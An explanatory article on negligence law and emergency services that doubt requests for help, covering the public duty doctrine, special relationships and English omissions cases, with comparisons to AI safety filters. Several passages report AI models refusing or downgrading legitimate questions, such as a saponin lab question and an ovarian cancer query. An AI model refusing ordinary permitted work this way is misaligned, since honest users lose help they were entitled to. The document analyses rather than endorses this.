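# Duty of care when a request for help is suspected of being false or malicious: emergency services and AI models

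## What does a duty of care require, and how does suspicion complicate it?

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular person. Anyone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them this duty, and people who sue emergency services often fail to do so. Suspicion that a request was false makes their position harder. Any service that answers requests for help receives some false ones, and staff who guard against them will sometimes turn away a person who told the truth. Dispatchers have long faced this problem. Companies that run AI models met it more recently, when they began to screen users' questions for signs of misuse. American and English courts have decided many cases about emergency services, but no reported decision yet concerns an AI model that wrongly refused a user, so lawyers in such a case would have to argue by analogy.

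On September 30, 2026, staff at a Nashville prison gave Christa Pike two lethal injections, which she survived. At 8:40 p.m. someone at the prison called 911 and said that an execution was under way, that "the person is not yet deceased" and that her breathing was labored and slow, according to the transcript in ABC News' *911 calls released in Christa Pike's botched execution* (2026). One of Pike's attorneys also called. *911 recordings show why ambulance was delayed after Pike's failed execution* (Sweeney, 2026) reports that the attorney and the other callers lacked the code that would have verified a call from the prison, and that prison workers told dispatchers several times that they needed no help. On one recording, a dispatcher describes trying to find out whether the emergency was real or someone was "just, basically, prank calling". About half an hour passed before prison officials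 confirmed the emergency, according to CBS News' *Emergency help for Christa Pike was delayed over confusion after botched execution* (2026). At 9:53 p.m. an ambulance was taking Pike to hospital.

In June of the same year, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, typed 500 common health questions into Claude Fable 5, a model that the company Anthropic had just released. An automated filter flagged 243 of them, including "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" but not "Does a lump mean cancer?" For each flagged question, the researchers saw an on-screen notice that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead. The questions came from a public test set rather than from patients, and the researchers did not record the second model's answers. Anthropic has since narrowed the filter, but a patient who typed the ovarian cancer question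 that week would probably have seen the same notice.

The dispatchers in Nashville were unsure whether to believe the call, and their doubt delayed help. The person asking about ovarian cancer was delayed by a general policy, without anyone at Anthropic considering that person or doubting their honesty. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The company knew the policy would affect innocent people, since the block included a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. In both cases, someone with an honest request got later or lesser help because of what other people might do.

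### The elements of negligence

Negligence is the part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that deals with careless injury. The person suing must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Negligence* gives the example of David, who is driving when his passenger Mary insists that he watch a video on her phone. He glances down, and the car veers and hits Sarah, who is lawfully crossing.

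David owed Sarah a duty of care because drivers owe one to the people around them on the road. A judge decides whether that duty exists. David breached it if a reasonably prudent driver would have kept looking ahead, which a jury usually decides. To prove causation, Sarah must show both that she would have escaped injury if David had watched the road (cause in fact) and that an injury like hers was a foreseeable result of looking away (proximate cause). The damage is her injuries and the losses they caused. If she had jumped clear unhurt, she would have had no claim, even though David would have been just as careless.

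A driver who has neglected his brakes for years then hits the ambulance taking Sarah to hospital, and she dies in the collision. David's glance is a cause in fact of her death, because without it she would not have been in the ambulance. Whether he must pay for her death as well as her first injuries depends on how broadly foreseeability is interpreted, which is open to dispute.

FindLaw's *Can I Sue a 911 Dispatcher?*, a guide for the general public, includes an invented case that puts a dispatcher in David's position. A mother collapses in her kitchen and her five-year-old dials 911. The operator takes the call for a prank and hangs up, then hangs up again when the child calls back. That evening the father finds the mother on the floor. She has had a stroke. The example assumes that an ambulance at the time of the first call would have left her much better off, though in a real lawsuit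 doctors on both sides would contest that. On that assumption, the family could show breach, causation and damage, but FindLaw explains that they would have trouble establishing a duty. In most American states a dispatcher owes members of the public no duty of care, partly because of the public duty doctrine, the rule that one injured person cannot sue in negligence to enforce a duty that a government owes to everyone. An older rule, which also covers private people, underlies that doctrine.

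### Harming and failing to help

David made Sarah's position worse, which lawyers call misfeasance, while the operator left the mother in the position she was already in, which they call nonfeasance. Abraham and Kendrick (2023) describe this important distinction in terms of duty: people who act generally have to take reasonable care not to cause physical harm, while a bystander who fails to rescue a pedestrian is guilty only of nonfeasance. A legal obligation to step in would be an "affirmative duty", which lawyers often say is exceptional.

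Judges have held that nobody has to rescue a stranger, even in cases where that is hard to accept. In *Yania v. Bigan*, a Pennsylvania case of 1959, a man persuaded a visitor on his land to jump into a cut that held eight or ten feet of water, then watched him drown. The court found no duty to help. In *I am Not My Guest's Keeper*, Seavey (1960) accepted the general rule and agreed that the visitor had been stupid to jump, but he thought the court's arguments missed the point, since the drowning man was the defendant's guest and the defendant had talked him into jumping. Scordato defends the American rule in *Understanding the Absence of a Duty to Reasonably Rescue*, but concedes that it doesn't match ordinary morality and that very few commentators have spoken well of it.

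English judges apply much the same rule, so Scordato's contrast with the law of the rest of the world is too strong. Two justices of the UK Supreme Court, Leggatt and Burrows (2024), restated the rule in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*. Police officers had attended a crash on an icy road before dawn. They put out a warning sign, swept up the debris, and drove off with the sign while the ice was still there. Within half an hour another driver skidded on it and hit Malcolm Tindall's car, killing him. The judges called the officers' conduct "a serious dereliction of their public duty", but his widow still lost. Leggatt and Burrows held that courts must compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had done nothing. In an earlier case, a fire brigade was therefore liable for switching off a building's sprinklers, which let the fire spread,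 but a brigade that ran short of water after failing to find working hydrants was not. English courts apply this test to public bodies and private parties alike, so it would also apply to a company.

The line between doing harm and failing to help is not always obvious. Leggatt and Burrows argue that a driver who parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake has done harm, although forgetting the handbrake can be seen as only a failure to act. They say the court should look at the whole activity, and without the driving there would have been no runaway car. Words can do harm as well. They discuss a man with a head injury whom a hospital receptionist told to expect a wait of four or five hours, when a triage nurse would have examined him within thirty minutes. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court treated the wrong information as a way of causing injury, and the hospital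 owed him a duty not to give it. A plain refusal may therefore carry less legal risk than a careless reply, which is awkward for anyone who answers requests for help. By the same reasoning, an AI model that gives a misleading answer may have done harm, while one that openly declines a question has, at first sight, only failed to help.

Many civil-law countries, whose law rests on codes in the continental European tradition, go further and make failure to assist a crime. Under the French penal code, a person who deliberately withholds help from someone in danger can be imprisoned for up to five years if helping would have put nobody at risk. Hardy (2018), in *Ambulance operator told dying woman*, reported the death of Naomi Musenga, a 22-year-old mother in Strasbourg who called for an ambulance with abdominal pain at the end of 2017. The operator refused to take her seriously and told her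 that everyone dies one day. She died some hours later, and in 2024 a court convicted the operator of failing to assist a person in danger. Because the failure must be deliberate, an operator who honestly believed that nobody was in danger would have at least an argument against the charge.

### Three different suspicions

"Fraud" here has a broader meaning than the crime of that name and covers pranks, hoaxes, false claims of need, and misuse disguised as an innocent request. Dispatchers have more reason to worry about it than they used to. Diaz (2026), in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers*, reported that hoaxers now use AI to produce synthetic voices and sound effects for believable false emergencies. People who suspect fraud may suspect quite different things, which affects what they should do next.

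Sometimes they suspect that the need isn't real, as in the Nashville case and the invented example of the operator and the five-year-old. They often have little evidence to go on. The Washington Supreme Court (2006) described a 1997 call in which a dispatcher heard what sounded like a man give a street address and say "heart attack" before hanging up. Her screen showed that he had called from a pay phone near a grocery store. Either a prankster or a frightened person with no phone at home might have made that call. This kind of doubt is about a matter of fact, so someone can resolve it by going to look.

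An emergency service may believe that a person needs help but suspect that the person is dangerous. In 2021 William Yurek had a heart attack at home in Seattle, and his son called 911. Medics arrived but waited outside for the police because there was a caution note on the address. Yurek died, and his family sued, alleging that the note was outdated and concerned a previous tenant. The city agreed to pay the family $1.86 million, according to CBS News' *Seattle to pay $1.86 million after man dies*. Sending someone to confirm the heart attack would not have helped, because the medics were worried about their own safety.

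AI developers mostly suspect that their help will be misused, rather than that the need for it is false. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, September 2026), a molecular biologist and a fellow researcher described asking several AI models how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells in patient samples so that laboratories can find the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor and four models from other developers answered. The researchers' need was real, but proving it would not have ruled out misuse, because a person planning harm also needs the answer. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Knowing who is asking and why would help more than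 knowing whether the question is sincere.

One request can raise more than one of these suspicions. In a swatting call, a hoaxer reports a shooting or a bomb to bring armed police to someone's door, so the call is both a false claim of need and an attempt to misuse the response. A check designed for one suspicion may not help with another. For example, a verification code shows that a call came from the prison, but not whether the person inside will attack the medics.

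### Two kinds of error

Services sort requests before they commit help. In medicine this is called triage, and it traditionally means ranking patients by urgency. A dispatcher who also weighs whether a call is genuine is sorting by a second criterion. A flag is a mark of suspicion on a request, an account, a caller or an address. A classifier is an automated system that sorts requests, here into suspicious and not suspicious. People can be flagged for things they did not do. Yurek's family says the flag that affected him was originally meant for a stranger. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never wrote can trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

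A false positive is a genuine request treated as false or malicious, such as the call from the prison. A false negative is a false or malicious request treated as genuine, such as a swatting call that brings armed officers to an innocent family. Demanding more proof lets fewer hoaxes through but turns away more honest people. Only a better way of telling genuine requests from false or malicious ones reduces both errors. Anthropic says it achieved some of this in August 2026 by retraining its biology classifier. It reports that the change cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests, and says it checked that the classifier still generally caught dangerous requests.

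Developers may count these errors differently from their users. Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope it has chosen to block, which includes virology and toxicology because such knowledge can be used for good or harm. If the classifier stops an honest virologist, Anthropic therefore counts that as a correct result, although she is a false positive in the sense used here because her request was genuine and she got less help than she asked for. Many scientists with genuine requests can therefore be blocked even when the published error rate is low.

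The four questions in any dispute over withheld help are whether the service owed this person a duty of care, whether its disbelief was reasonable, whether that disbelief caused the loss, and who pays.

In Nashville, a court would have to weigh the missing code and the prison workers' denials against repeated calls from people who described a dying woman. It would also have to separate the harm the drugs did to Pike from any harm the delay added. With the ovarian cancer question, no individual decided to disbelieve the request, so the dispute would be about the people who decided how much the classifier should block. Causation would depend on whether the second model answered just as well. According to FindLaw, dispatchers in most states are immune from most negligence claims. Unless their conduct was far worse than ordinary carelessness, they pay no damages even when they breach a duty of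 care, and the person who asked for help bears the loss.

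## Why is an emergency service usually not liable for failing to respond?

American lawyers usually trace the public duty doctrine to *South v. Maryland* (1855), a claim against a Maryland sheriff. In 1850 a group of men threatened Jonathan Pottle's life and held him for four days until he paid them $2,500. Pottle said that the sheriff, Daniel South, was there and had the power to stop them but refused. Pottle won at trial, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment without a published dissent. It held that a person could sue a sheriff for failing to carry out a court order for that person's benefit, or for carrying it out badly. Keeping the peace, however, was a duty to the public, and a sheriff who neglected it was "punishable by indictment only", so the state could prosecute him but the victim could not sue. Justice Grier, who wrote the opinion, said that nobody could find a case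 in which the victim of a mob or riot had won such a lawsuit.

Some courts instead cite Thomas Cooley's 1880 treatise on torts as the source, according to the Illinois Supreme Court's *Coleman v. East Joliet Fire Protection District* (2016). Cooley wrote that when an official owes a duty to the public, failing to perform it is a public injury that only a public prosecution can redress. Courts later shortened this to the maxim that a duty to all is a duty to no one.

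The maxim is weak logically, because David, the distracted driver in the textbook example, owed care to everyone near his car and Sarah could still sue him. The sheriff's case is different because he only failed to rescue Pottle, whereas David hit Sarah. But unlike an ordinary bystander, a sheriff is already required by law to step in. The maxim means that he can break this legal requirement without wronging the victim. South's case concerned the personal liability of an officer and of the people who had guaranteed his official bond, but later courts extended the idea to cities and counties.

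### Riss and Warren

Burton Pugach, a lawyer whom Linda Riss had rejected, terrorized her for more than six months and threatened to have her killed or maimed. Starting in February 1959, she repeatedly asked the New York police for help. One detective told her that she would have to be hurt before the police could do anything. On June 14, at a party for her engagement to another man, a caller warned her that it was her "last chance". She begged the police for help, and they refused. The next day a man hired by Pugach threw lye in her face, blinding her in one eye and badly damaging the other. The police then guarded her around the clock for three and a half years.

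In *Riss v. City of New York* (1968), six of the seven judges on the New York Court of Appeals held that the city was not liable. Judge Breitel wrote that a community has limited police, and that its elected branches decide where to send them. He argued that if anyone who asked for protection and probably needed it could sue, courts would be allocating officers, and nobody could predict how far the liability would go. He accepted that ordinary negligence law applies to public hospitals, transit systems and highways, which people use directly. In 2013 the same court treated a city ambulance crew like the police, although a crew treats one patient at a time and so, by Breitel's reasoning, seems more like a hospital than a police patrol.

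In Carolyn Warren's case the police did respond. Early on March 16, 1975, two men broke into the Washington rooming house where she lived and raped a woman on the floor below. Warren phoned the police, who assured her that help would come promptly. Her call reached headquarters at 6:23 a.m., and a dispatcher gave it a lower priority than a crime in progress should have had. One officer drove through the alley behind the house without stopping. Another knocked at the front door and left when nobody answered, and by 6:33 all the officers had gone. Warren called again at 6:42 and was again told that help was on the way, but no officers were dispatched. Thinking the police might be inside, she and her roommate called down to the woman below, revealing where they were to one of the intruders. The men held the three women captive for fourteen hours, raping and beating them.

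In *Warren v. District of Columbia* (1981), the full D.C. Court of Appeals held that police have no legal duty to a particular person unless they have a special relationship with that person, and that an ordinary response to a crime does not create one. The decision vacated an earlier ruling by a three-judge panel that the police owed Warren and her roommate a special duty. Judge Kelly, dissenting in part, discussed assurances of protection on which a victim justifiably relies, an idea that other courts have used to find a duty to a caller.

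In the same decision, the court rejected a claim by Wilfred Nichol. Strangers had broken Nichol's jaw at a traffic light. A policeman told Nichol's companion to stop trying to identify the attackers, then failed to identify them himself, so Nichol could not sue them. Although the officer had prevented someone else from helping, as well as failing to help, the court held that he had neglected only his duty to the public.

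### Do the reasons for the rule hold up?

Judge Keating, the lone dissenter in Riss's case, summed up the city's position as "Because we owe a duty to everybody, we owe it to nobody." He called the fear of financial disaster a myth, citing the roughly 10,000 claims New York received each year, on which it paid out less than $8 million from a budget of more than $6 billion. But those figures cannot show what claims for failing to protect people would cost, because they come from years when the city rarely had to pay such claims.

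Keating was more persuasive about negligence law's existing limits. A victim would still have to prove that the police were careless and that their carelessness caused the injury. Keating thought the police had done enough after Riss's first calls by making a preliminary investigation. In his view, officers who hear of a threat should inquire, and may put the matter aside if they find nothing to support it. He thought they had to do more once other witnesses had backed up her story. His test would suit any service that doubts a request, since it allows disbelief but requires someone to check. Under the majority's rule, a court never considers whether the disbelief was reasonable.

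Breitel's point about budgets is a good one when the complaint is that a city hired too few officers, because judges are badly placed to decide how many it needs. But no police commissioner had decided to ignore Riss because he was short of staff. Keating blamed "plain negligence" by the people Riss dealt with. FindLaw's hypothetical operator was also negligent, hanging up on a five-year-old when sending one ambulance could have avoided the harm. Keating added that courts already affect budgets whenever they make a city pay for a broken sidewalk or bad hospital records. The city can then spend money on improvements or keep paying damages. Without liability, he argued, cities practiced "false bookkeeping", because victims bore the cost of bad policing and it never appeared in the cities' accounts.

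Hoaxes somewhat strengthen the argument about scarce resources. An ambulance sent to a prank call is not available for the next patient, and a service that feared lawsuits might send an ambulance to every call. But a court could consider this when deciding what a reasonable dispatcher would have done, without having to hold that the dispatcher owed the caller no duty of care.

Keating's most serious charge was that the doctrine brought back, under the name "public duty", an immunity that the legislature had abolished. For most of American history, people could not sue a state without its consent. New York gave that consent in a statute that made no exception for police or fire protection. *Judge Stewart F. Hancock on Municipal Liability* (Hancock, 1993) describes Keating as the lead advocate for abolishing the rule after Chief Judge Desmond, an earlier critic, retired. Justice Tom Chambers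 later made the same objection in Washington State, whose legislature had made governments liable for their torts to the same extent as private persons. He argued that judges who excused a government because its duty was to everyone were undoing the legislature's decision.

Defenders reply that the two rules are different, because immunity protects a defendant who has broken a duty, while under the public duty rule there was no duty to break. The history in *Coleman* is consistent with both views. The Illinois Supreme Court abolished the immunity of local governments in 1959 and first acknowledged the public duty rule in 1968. The lead opinion explains that nobody had needed the rule while immunity blocked every claim. But the order of events would have been the same if judges had wanted a replacement for the lost immunity.

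### No duty, immunity and the Constitution

People who sue an emergency service for negligence may face two separate barriers, the public duty doctrine and immunity, which courts and commentators often treat as one. The public duty doctrine is judge-made law. It applies however badly the service behaved, so even a dispatcher who ignored a call out of spite would have a defense. A claimant can usually overcome it only by proving a special relationship.

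Immunity now comes mostly from statutes, and it matters only if there was a duty. The oldest form, sovereign immunity, rested on the English theory that the king could do no wrong. Courts gave local governments a similar protection. In 1844 the Illinois court held that a county was not liable for an unsafe bridge, because the court wanted to keep public money for public purposes. Cities had less protection and could be liable for activities that resembled a business. Most legislatures have since allowed people to sue governments, with listed exceptions. Some exceptions are absolute, while others cover policy choices, such as how many fire stations to open, but not careless work by the people who carry them out. Emergency services often have a limited immunity that covers ordinary negligence but not gross negligence. In Illinois the immunity does not cover "willful and wanton" conduct, which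 means deliberate harm or a conscious disregard for someone's safety.

Some victims try to avoid both barriers by claiming that a government violated their constitutional rights, but the U.S. Supreme Court created a third barrier in two cases. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), county social workers received reports that a boy named Joshua was being abused but left him in his father's care. When Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The court held, six to three, that the due process clause, which forbids a state to take life, liberty or property without fair procedures, does not require the state to protect people from private violence. The justices made an exception for people in state custody. As a prisoner, Christa Pike would therefore have a stronger constitutional argument, at least against the prison, than most people who need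 an ambulance.

The court went further in *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005). Jessica Gonzales had a restraining order against her estranged husband, who took their three daughters in June 1999. She contacted the police repeatedly over several hours. They told her to wait and see whether he brought the girls back, and he killed all three. A Colorado statute seemed to require officers to enforce such orders, but seven of the nine justices held that she had no constitutional right to enforcement. The two decisions rule out these claims under the federal Constitution, but a state can still make its police liable for negligence under its own law.

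### Coretta Coleman's 911 call

An Illinois case shows why the difference between no duty and immunity matters. At 6:10 p.m. on June 7, 2008, Coretta Coleman, 58, called 911 from her home near Joliet and said she could not breathe. The county operator transferred her to another dispatch center and hung up without telling anyone there what was wrong. The second dispatcher heard nobody on the line, called back twice and got a busy signal. He sent an ambulance to an "unknown medical emergency".

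The crew arrived at 6:19, found the doors locked, and knocked and shouted. They asked the dispatch center to phone the house but never got an answer. Their supervisor ordered them to leave, and they reported "no patient". According to the Illinois Appellate Court's *Coleman v. East Joliet Fire Protection District* (2014), one crew member testified that the busy signal would have justified breaking in, but nobody had told him about it. After neighbors called 911, the dispatcher sent a second ambulance to the wrong street. It reached the house 41 minutes after Coleman's call, and she was pronounced dead at the hospital. Nobody had accused her of a hoax, but the first crew took the unanswered door as a sign that nobody needed them, while the dispatch center had information suggesting otherwise.

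Her family conceded that two state statutes on emergency services barred their claims for ordinary negligence, but they pursued claims for willful and wanton conduct, which the statutes allowed. The trial court dismissed these claims under the public duty rule. Illinois had an exception for people to whom a government owed a special duty, but the court held that it did not apply because Coleman had made the first contact and had not been under the defendants' direct control. The Illinois Appellate Court agreed.

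In January 2016 the Illinois Supreme Court reversed those decisions four to three and abolished the rule, but no single explanation won a majority. Justice Kilbride, joined by one colleague, wrote that the case law had become muddled, that the rule blocked claims the legislature had chosen to allow, and that the immunity statutes had made it obsolete. Justice Freeman, also joined by one colleague, thought the rule was a relic of sovereign immunity. The state's 1970 constitution had abolished sovereign immunity except where the legislature provided for it, so in his view judges no longer had the power to apply the rule.

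Justice Thomas, writing for the three dissenters, objected that only the court's membership had changed since it reaffirmed the rule in 1998. He also argued that an exception to an immunity cannot create a duty. That is logically correct, but under his approach the exception for willful conduct would almost never have applied in lawsuits against public 911 centers, because people who call 911 nearly always make the first contact and are hardly ever under the dispatcher's control.

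Thomas made a stronger point when he criticized Kilbride for leaving out the weather. Tornadoes were striking the county that evening, and the dispatch center sent 17 units to the disaster in about nine minutes. He wrote that emergency staff have to set priorities without hindsight. The storm might well explain why nobody phoned the house for the first crew. It is a reason for a court to judge the dispatchers leniently, and it would matter equally whether the test was ordinary negligence or willful conduct.

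The ruling gave the Coleman family only limited help, because the immunity statutes remained in force. The court sent the case back for a decision on whether the defendants' conduct had been willful and wanton. If a dispatcher in Illinois carelessly mistakes a real emergency for a prank, the victim still cannot recover damages for that carelessness alone. After the decision, members of the Illinois General Assembly introduced the *Public Duty Rule Codification Act*, a bill to restore the old rule, and members of the next General Assembly introduced another with the same title.

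### Differences between states

Most states kept the doctrine after they gave up sovereign immunity. Kilbride's opinion listed six that did not follow it in 2016: Kansas, Missouri, Nebraska, New Mexico, Oregon and Wisconsin. It also listed five states, including Alaska, Arizona and Colorado, where courts had abandoned or narrowed the doctrine and legislatures had then restored it. Florida's supreme court abandoned the doctrine but later retreated from that decision. Experience in the six states without the doctrine would be the best test of whether liability ruins local governments, but neither side in *Coleman* offered figures from them.

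Utah has kept the doctrine. Residents and business owners in Salt Lake City sued the city for failing to clear homeless encampments from public land near their properties. They described break-ins, fires and threats, and argued that the city had the same duty as any landowner to keep its land free of nuisances. In *Barrani v. Salt Lake City* (2025), the Utah Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It reasoned that the city could clear the camps only by using its powers as a government, which it had to use for everyone. The residents' lawyers had asked the court to abandon the doctrine, but conceded at the hearing that a 2014 statute had written it into Utah law. Keating's objection has less force in Utah because legislators chose the rule themselves.

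*Barrani* concerned a nuisance, but two parts of its reasoning also apply to emergency calls. The justices confirmed that in Utah the doctrine covers only failures to act, so a government that actively injures someone cannot use it. They also held that only the government's own actions can create a special relationship, so a person cannot create one just by making himself known to the government. A 911 caller in Utah would therefore need to point to something the dispatcher did or said, as well as the call.

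The Utah Supreme Court acknowledged that a private person might sometimes be liable for an omission when a government would not be. An AI developer is not a government, so it could not use the public duty doctrine and would have to rely on the general rule that nobody has to rescue a stranger.

### The English approach

English courts have no public duty doctrine because they treat public bodies like private people. They will hold the police liable for injuries that officers cause. In 2018, the UK Supreme Court held that two officers owed a duty of care to an elderly woman they injured while arresting a suspect in the street. When the police merely fail to help, English courts usually reach the same result as American ones, but they apply the omissions rule, which also decided the claim over Malcolm Tindall's death.

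The leading case on emergency calls is *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015). At 2:29 a.m. on August 5, 2009, Joanna Michael dialed 999 from her home in Cardiff and said that her former partner had attacked her and was coming back. The call went to the neighboring Gwent force, whose handler marked it for an immediate response. The handler passed the details to South Wales Police but left out the man's threat to kill Michael, and South Wales Police gave the call a lower priority that allowed an hour to respond. At 2:43 Michael called again and screamed. Officers arrived eight minutes later and found that her former partner had stabbed her to death.

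Five of the seven judges held that neither force owed her a duty of care in negligence. Lord Toulson wrote for the majority that English law does not generally make anyone liable for failing to prevent harm by a third person, and that being a public body does not change this. He doubted that liability would improve policing and thought its cost could be significant. Breitel had raised the same concerns, but Toulson treated them as reasons not to create an exception to a rule that applies to everyone. Lord Kerr and Lady Hale, dissenting, would have recognized a duty where the police know, or ought to know, of an imminent threat to a particular person.

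Michael's family could also sue under the Human Rights Act 1998, an option that *DeShaney* largely rules out for Americans. The Act lets people sue public authorities for breaching the right to life, which can require the police to act when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person. All seven judges allowed this claim to go to trial, where a court could decide whether the police should have understood how much danger Michael was in.

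## When does answering a call create a duty to the caller?

Joanna Michael's family lost their negligence claim partly because nobody had promised her anything definite. The Gwent call handler said only that she would pass the call on to South Wales Police, not how soon officers would come. A firmer promise might have changed the result. American courts make a similar exception to the public duty doctrine when a city had a special relationship with the injured person. Usually, this requires that city staff dealt with the person directly and promised help, and that the person relied on the promise.

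### The New York test

In *Cuffy v. City of New York*, Judge Titone (1987) listed four things, all of which an injured person must prove. The city must have taken on a duty to act for that person, through a promise or through its actions. Its employees must have known that doing nothing could lead to harm. The person must have had some direct contact with those employees, and must have justifiably relied on what the city undertook to do.

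Amalia De Long's case, which the same court had decided four years earlier, meets all of these conditions. At 9:29 a.m. on October 25, 1976, De Long dialed 911 from her home in Kenmore, a village next to Buffalo. According to the New York Court of Appeals' *De Long v. Erie County* (1983), she said that a burglar was trying to break in, gave her address as 319 Victoria and asked the police to come right away. The operator replied, "Okay, right away," and the call ended after about 14 seconds. The operator wrote down 219 instead of 319 and assumed that she meant Victoria Avenue in Buffalo, although she lived on Victoria Boulevard in Kenmore, about 1,300 feet from the village's police station. Officers in Buffalo reported that no such address existed. At 9:34 the dispatcher told them to disregard the call because he assumed it was a "fake". About eight minutes later De Long ran out of her house,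 bleeding from several stab wounds, and died soon afterward.

The operator's reply served as the promise, and New York courts require little more than that. In 2021 an appeal court let a claim proceed because a 911 operator had said "we are on our way", as reported in New York Appellate Digest's *Rare Case in Which a Special Relationship*. According to Graziano's *Municipal Corporations* (1983), the intermediate court in De Long's case also gave weight to the city and county having told the public to use 911 in an emergency. But that alone could not create a special relationship, because it is equally true of everyone who dials the number.

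De Long had told the operator about the burglar, and the operator had stamped her call as high priority, so the city and county knew that she was in danger. The city was still liable even though the dispatcher later believed the call was a fake. The jury awarded the family $800,000 and held the city and the county each responsible for half. The dispatcher could easily have checked his suspicion. When officers could not find an address, he was supposed to tell the operator or a supervisor, who would replay the recording or look for a street of the same name in another town. However, in a passage that the legal research service Alexi reproduces, the judges wrote that juries must allow for some mistakes in emergency work, even in a well-run service.

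De Long had spoken to the operator herself, which satisfied the requirement of direct contact. She also relied on his promise by staying inside when she could have left by the front door and been safe, as Hancock (1993) explains in *Municipal Liability Through a Judge's Eyes*.

The Cuffys also had a promise from the police, but they lost their case. On July 27, 1981, Joel Aitkins, who rented the ground floor of their house in the Bronx, attacked Eleanor Cuffy. At about eleven that night, her husband Joseph went to the police station and said he would move his family out immediately unless the police made an arrest. A lieutenant told him not to worry, because the police would arrest Aitkins or do something else "first thing in the morning". The Cuffys unpacked their bags, and the police did nothing. At about seven the next evening, Aitkins hit the Cuffys' son Ralston, who was visiting, with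 a baseball bat. Eleanor and another son, Cyril, ran to help, and Aitkins's wife slashed them with a knife.

Ralston's claim failed on both contact and reliance. He lived elsewhere, had not spoken to the police and apparently knew nothing of the promise. Titone accepted that Joseph's visit to the station counted as contact for Eleanor and Cyril, since everyone there knew he was asking on behalf of his household. But Eleanor had looked out of the window during the day and seen no police cars. Titone held that by midday she and Cyril knew or should have known the police were not coming, so they could no longer justifiably rely on the promise. The ruling is hard on a family who would have had to leave their home by evening because the police had broken their word. Still, they had several hours to make other plans, whereas De Long had about thirteen minutes and no reason to think anything had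 gone wrong.

### When someone else makes the call

People in the worst emergencies often cannot call for themselves. In April 1984 a man attacked Deborah Kircher in a parking lot in Jamestown, New York, and drove off with her in her car. Two bystanders chased the car until they met a police officer, who took a description of it and said he would "call it in" but never did. The man raped and beat Kircher and left her locked in the trunk, and nobody found her for about twelve hours.

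Kircher lost in *Kircher v. City of Jamestown*, 74 N.Y.2d 251 (1989), because she had never spoken to the police and could not have relied on a promise she had not heard. The majority warned that without the requirements of direct contact and reliance, a city could face a claim every time it failed to act on a report of a crime. Judge Hancock dissented. He saw no reason why it should matter that Kircher's rescuers, rather than Kircher herself, had relied on the police. The officer had already decided to act, so the case did not require a court to decide how a city should use its police. The majority mainly wanted to limit the number of people who could sue, which led Hancock to complain that "the reason for the limitation is the limitation itself". Hancock had the better argument, because the majority feared claims by the victim of any reported crime, while Kircher's claim also depended on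 a promise that had made two people stop following her attacker.

The court has since applied the rule to ambulances. Richard Laratro had a stroke at work, and his friend and coworker Carol Edelson dialed 911. The operator said that an ambulance would come "as soon as possible". It took 35 minutes, allegedly because the operator had told the crew only that Laratro was "sick". Edelson testified that she would have had him driven to hospital if she had known how long the ambulance would take. Judge Smith (2006), in *Laratro v City of New York*, held that another person's contact and reliance count only if that person was acting for a member of their immediate family. A patient who cannot speak therefore has a better claim in New York if his wife dials 911 than if a colleague does.

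Relatives can also lose their claim if they keep pressing officials to act. Laura Cummings, a 23-year-old with developmental disabilities, lived with her mother. Her brother Richard heard from another relative that she had suspicious injuries, and he reported them through a family friend. Caseworkers visited, found nothing and closed the case. In January 2010 her mother and another brother murdered her. In *Maldovan v. County of Erie* (2022), Judge Troutman agreed with the lower court that Richard had not relied on the caseworkers, because he had called twice more to ask them to reopen the case. This reasoning is sound if the wrong is giving people a false sense of security. But it means that a family that sensibly distrusts an official's assurance can have a weaker claim than one that believes it.

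### The undertaking rule

The New York test is a strict version of a more general rule about undertakings. A person who undertakes to help someone they had no duty to help must do so with reasonable care. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, summarizes case law in its Restatements, which courts often follow. Section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, from 1965, applies to anyone who undertakes services, paid or unpaid, that they should recognize as necessary to protect another person. If they are careless, they are liable for physical harm if their carelessness increased the risk of it or the other person suffered it because of relying on them.

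A hiker who finds a stranger with a broken leg beside a track is allowed to walk past. He can be liable if he tries to carry the man and drops him down a slope, because he has increased the risk. He can also be liable if he says he will send a rescue team and forgets, and the man is harmed because he relied on that and waved the next hiker on. But if the hiker splints the leg so badly that it makes no difference, and nobody else would have come, he is probably not liable. Alexi's *What is the effect of a jury's refusal to instruct the jury* excerpts a similar 1985 case, in which a California appeal court held that a county was not liable for trying to help someone, because its attempt had neither increased the risk nor led that person to rely on it.

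Section 42 of the *Restatement (Third)* replaced section 323 in 2012 and clarifies the same two conditions. Courts are to compare the risk with what it would have been if no one had undertaken to help, so it is not enough to show that better help would have lowered the risk. Reliance by a third person also counts, so under section 42 Laratro could have pointed to Edelson's reliance, and Kircher to that of the two bystanders. New York's judges have kept their narrower rule for claims against cities.

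### Norg v. City of Seattle

Washington State used to require something similar to the New York test in most claims about 911 calls, including an express assurance of help. An opinion published by Washington Courts gives the example of a woman who asked for a police escort so she could collect her belongings from her estranged husband. The operator said "we're going to send somebody there", but twenty minutes later no officer had set out, and her husband shot her dead while she waited. In 2023 the state's supreme court allowed a couple to sue without relying on that test.

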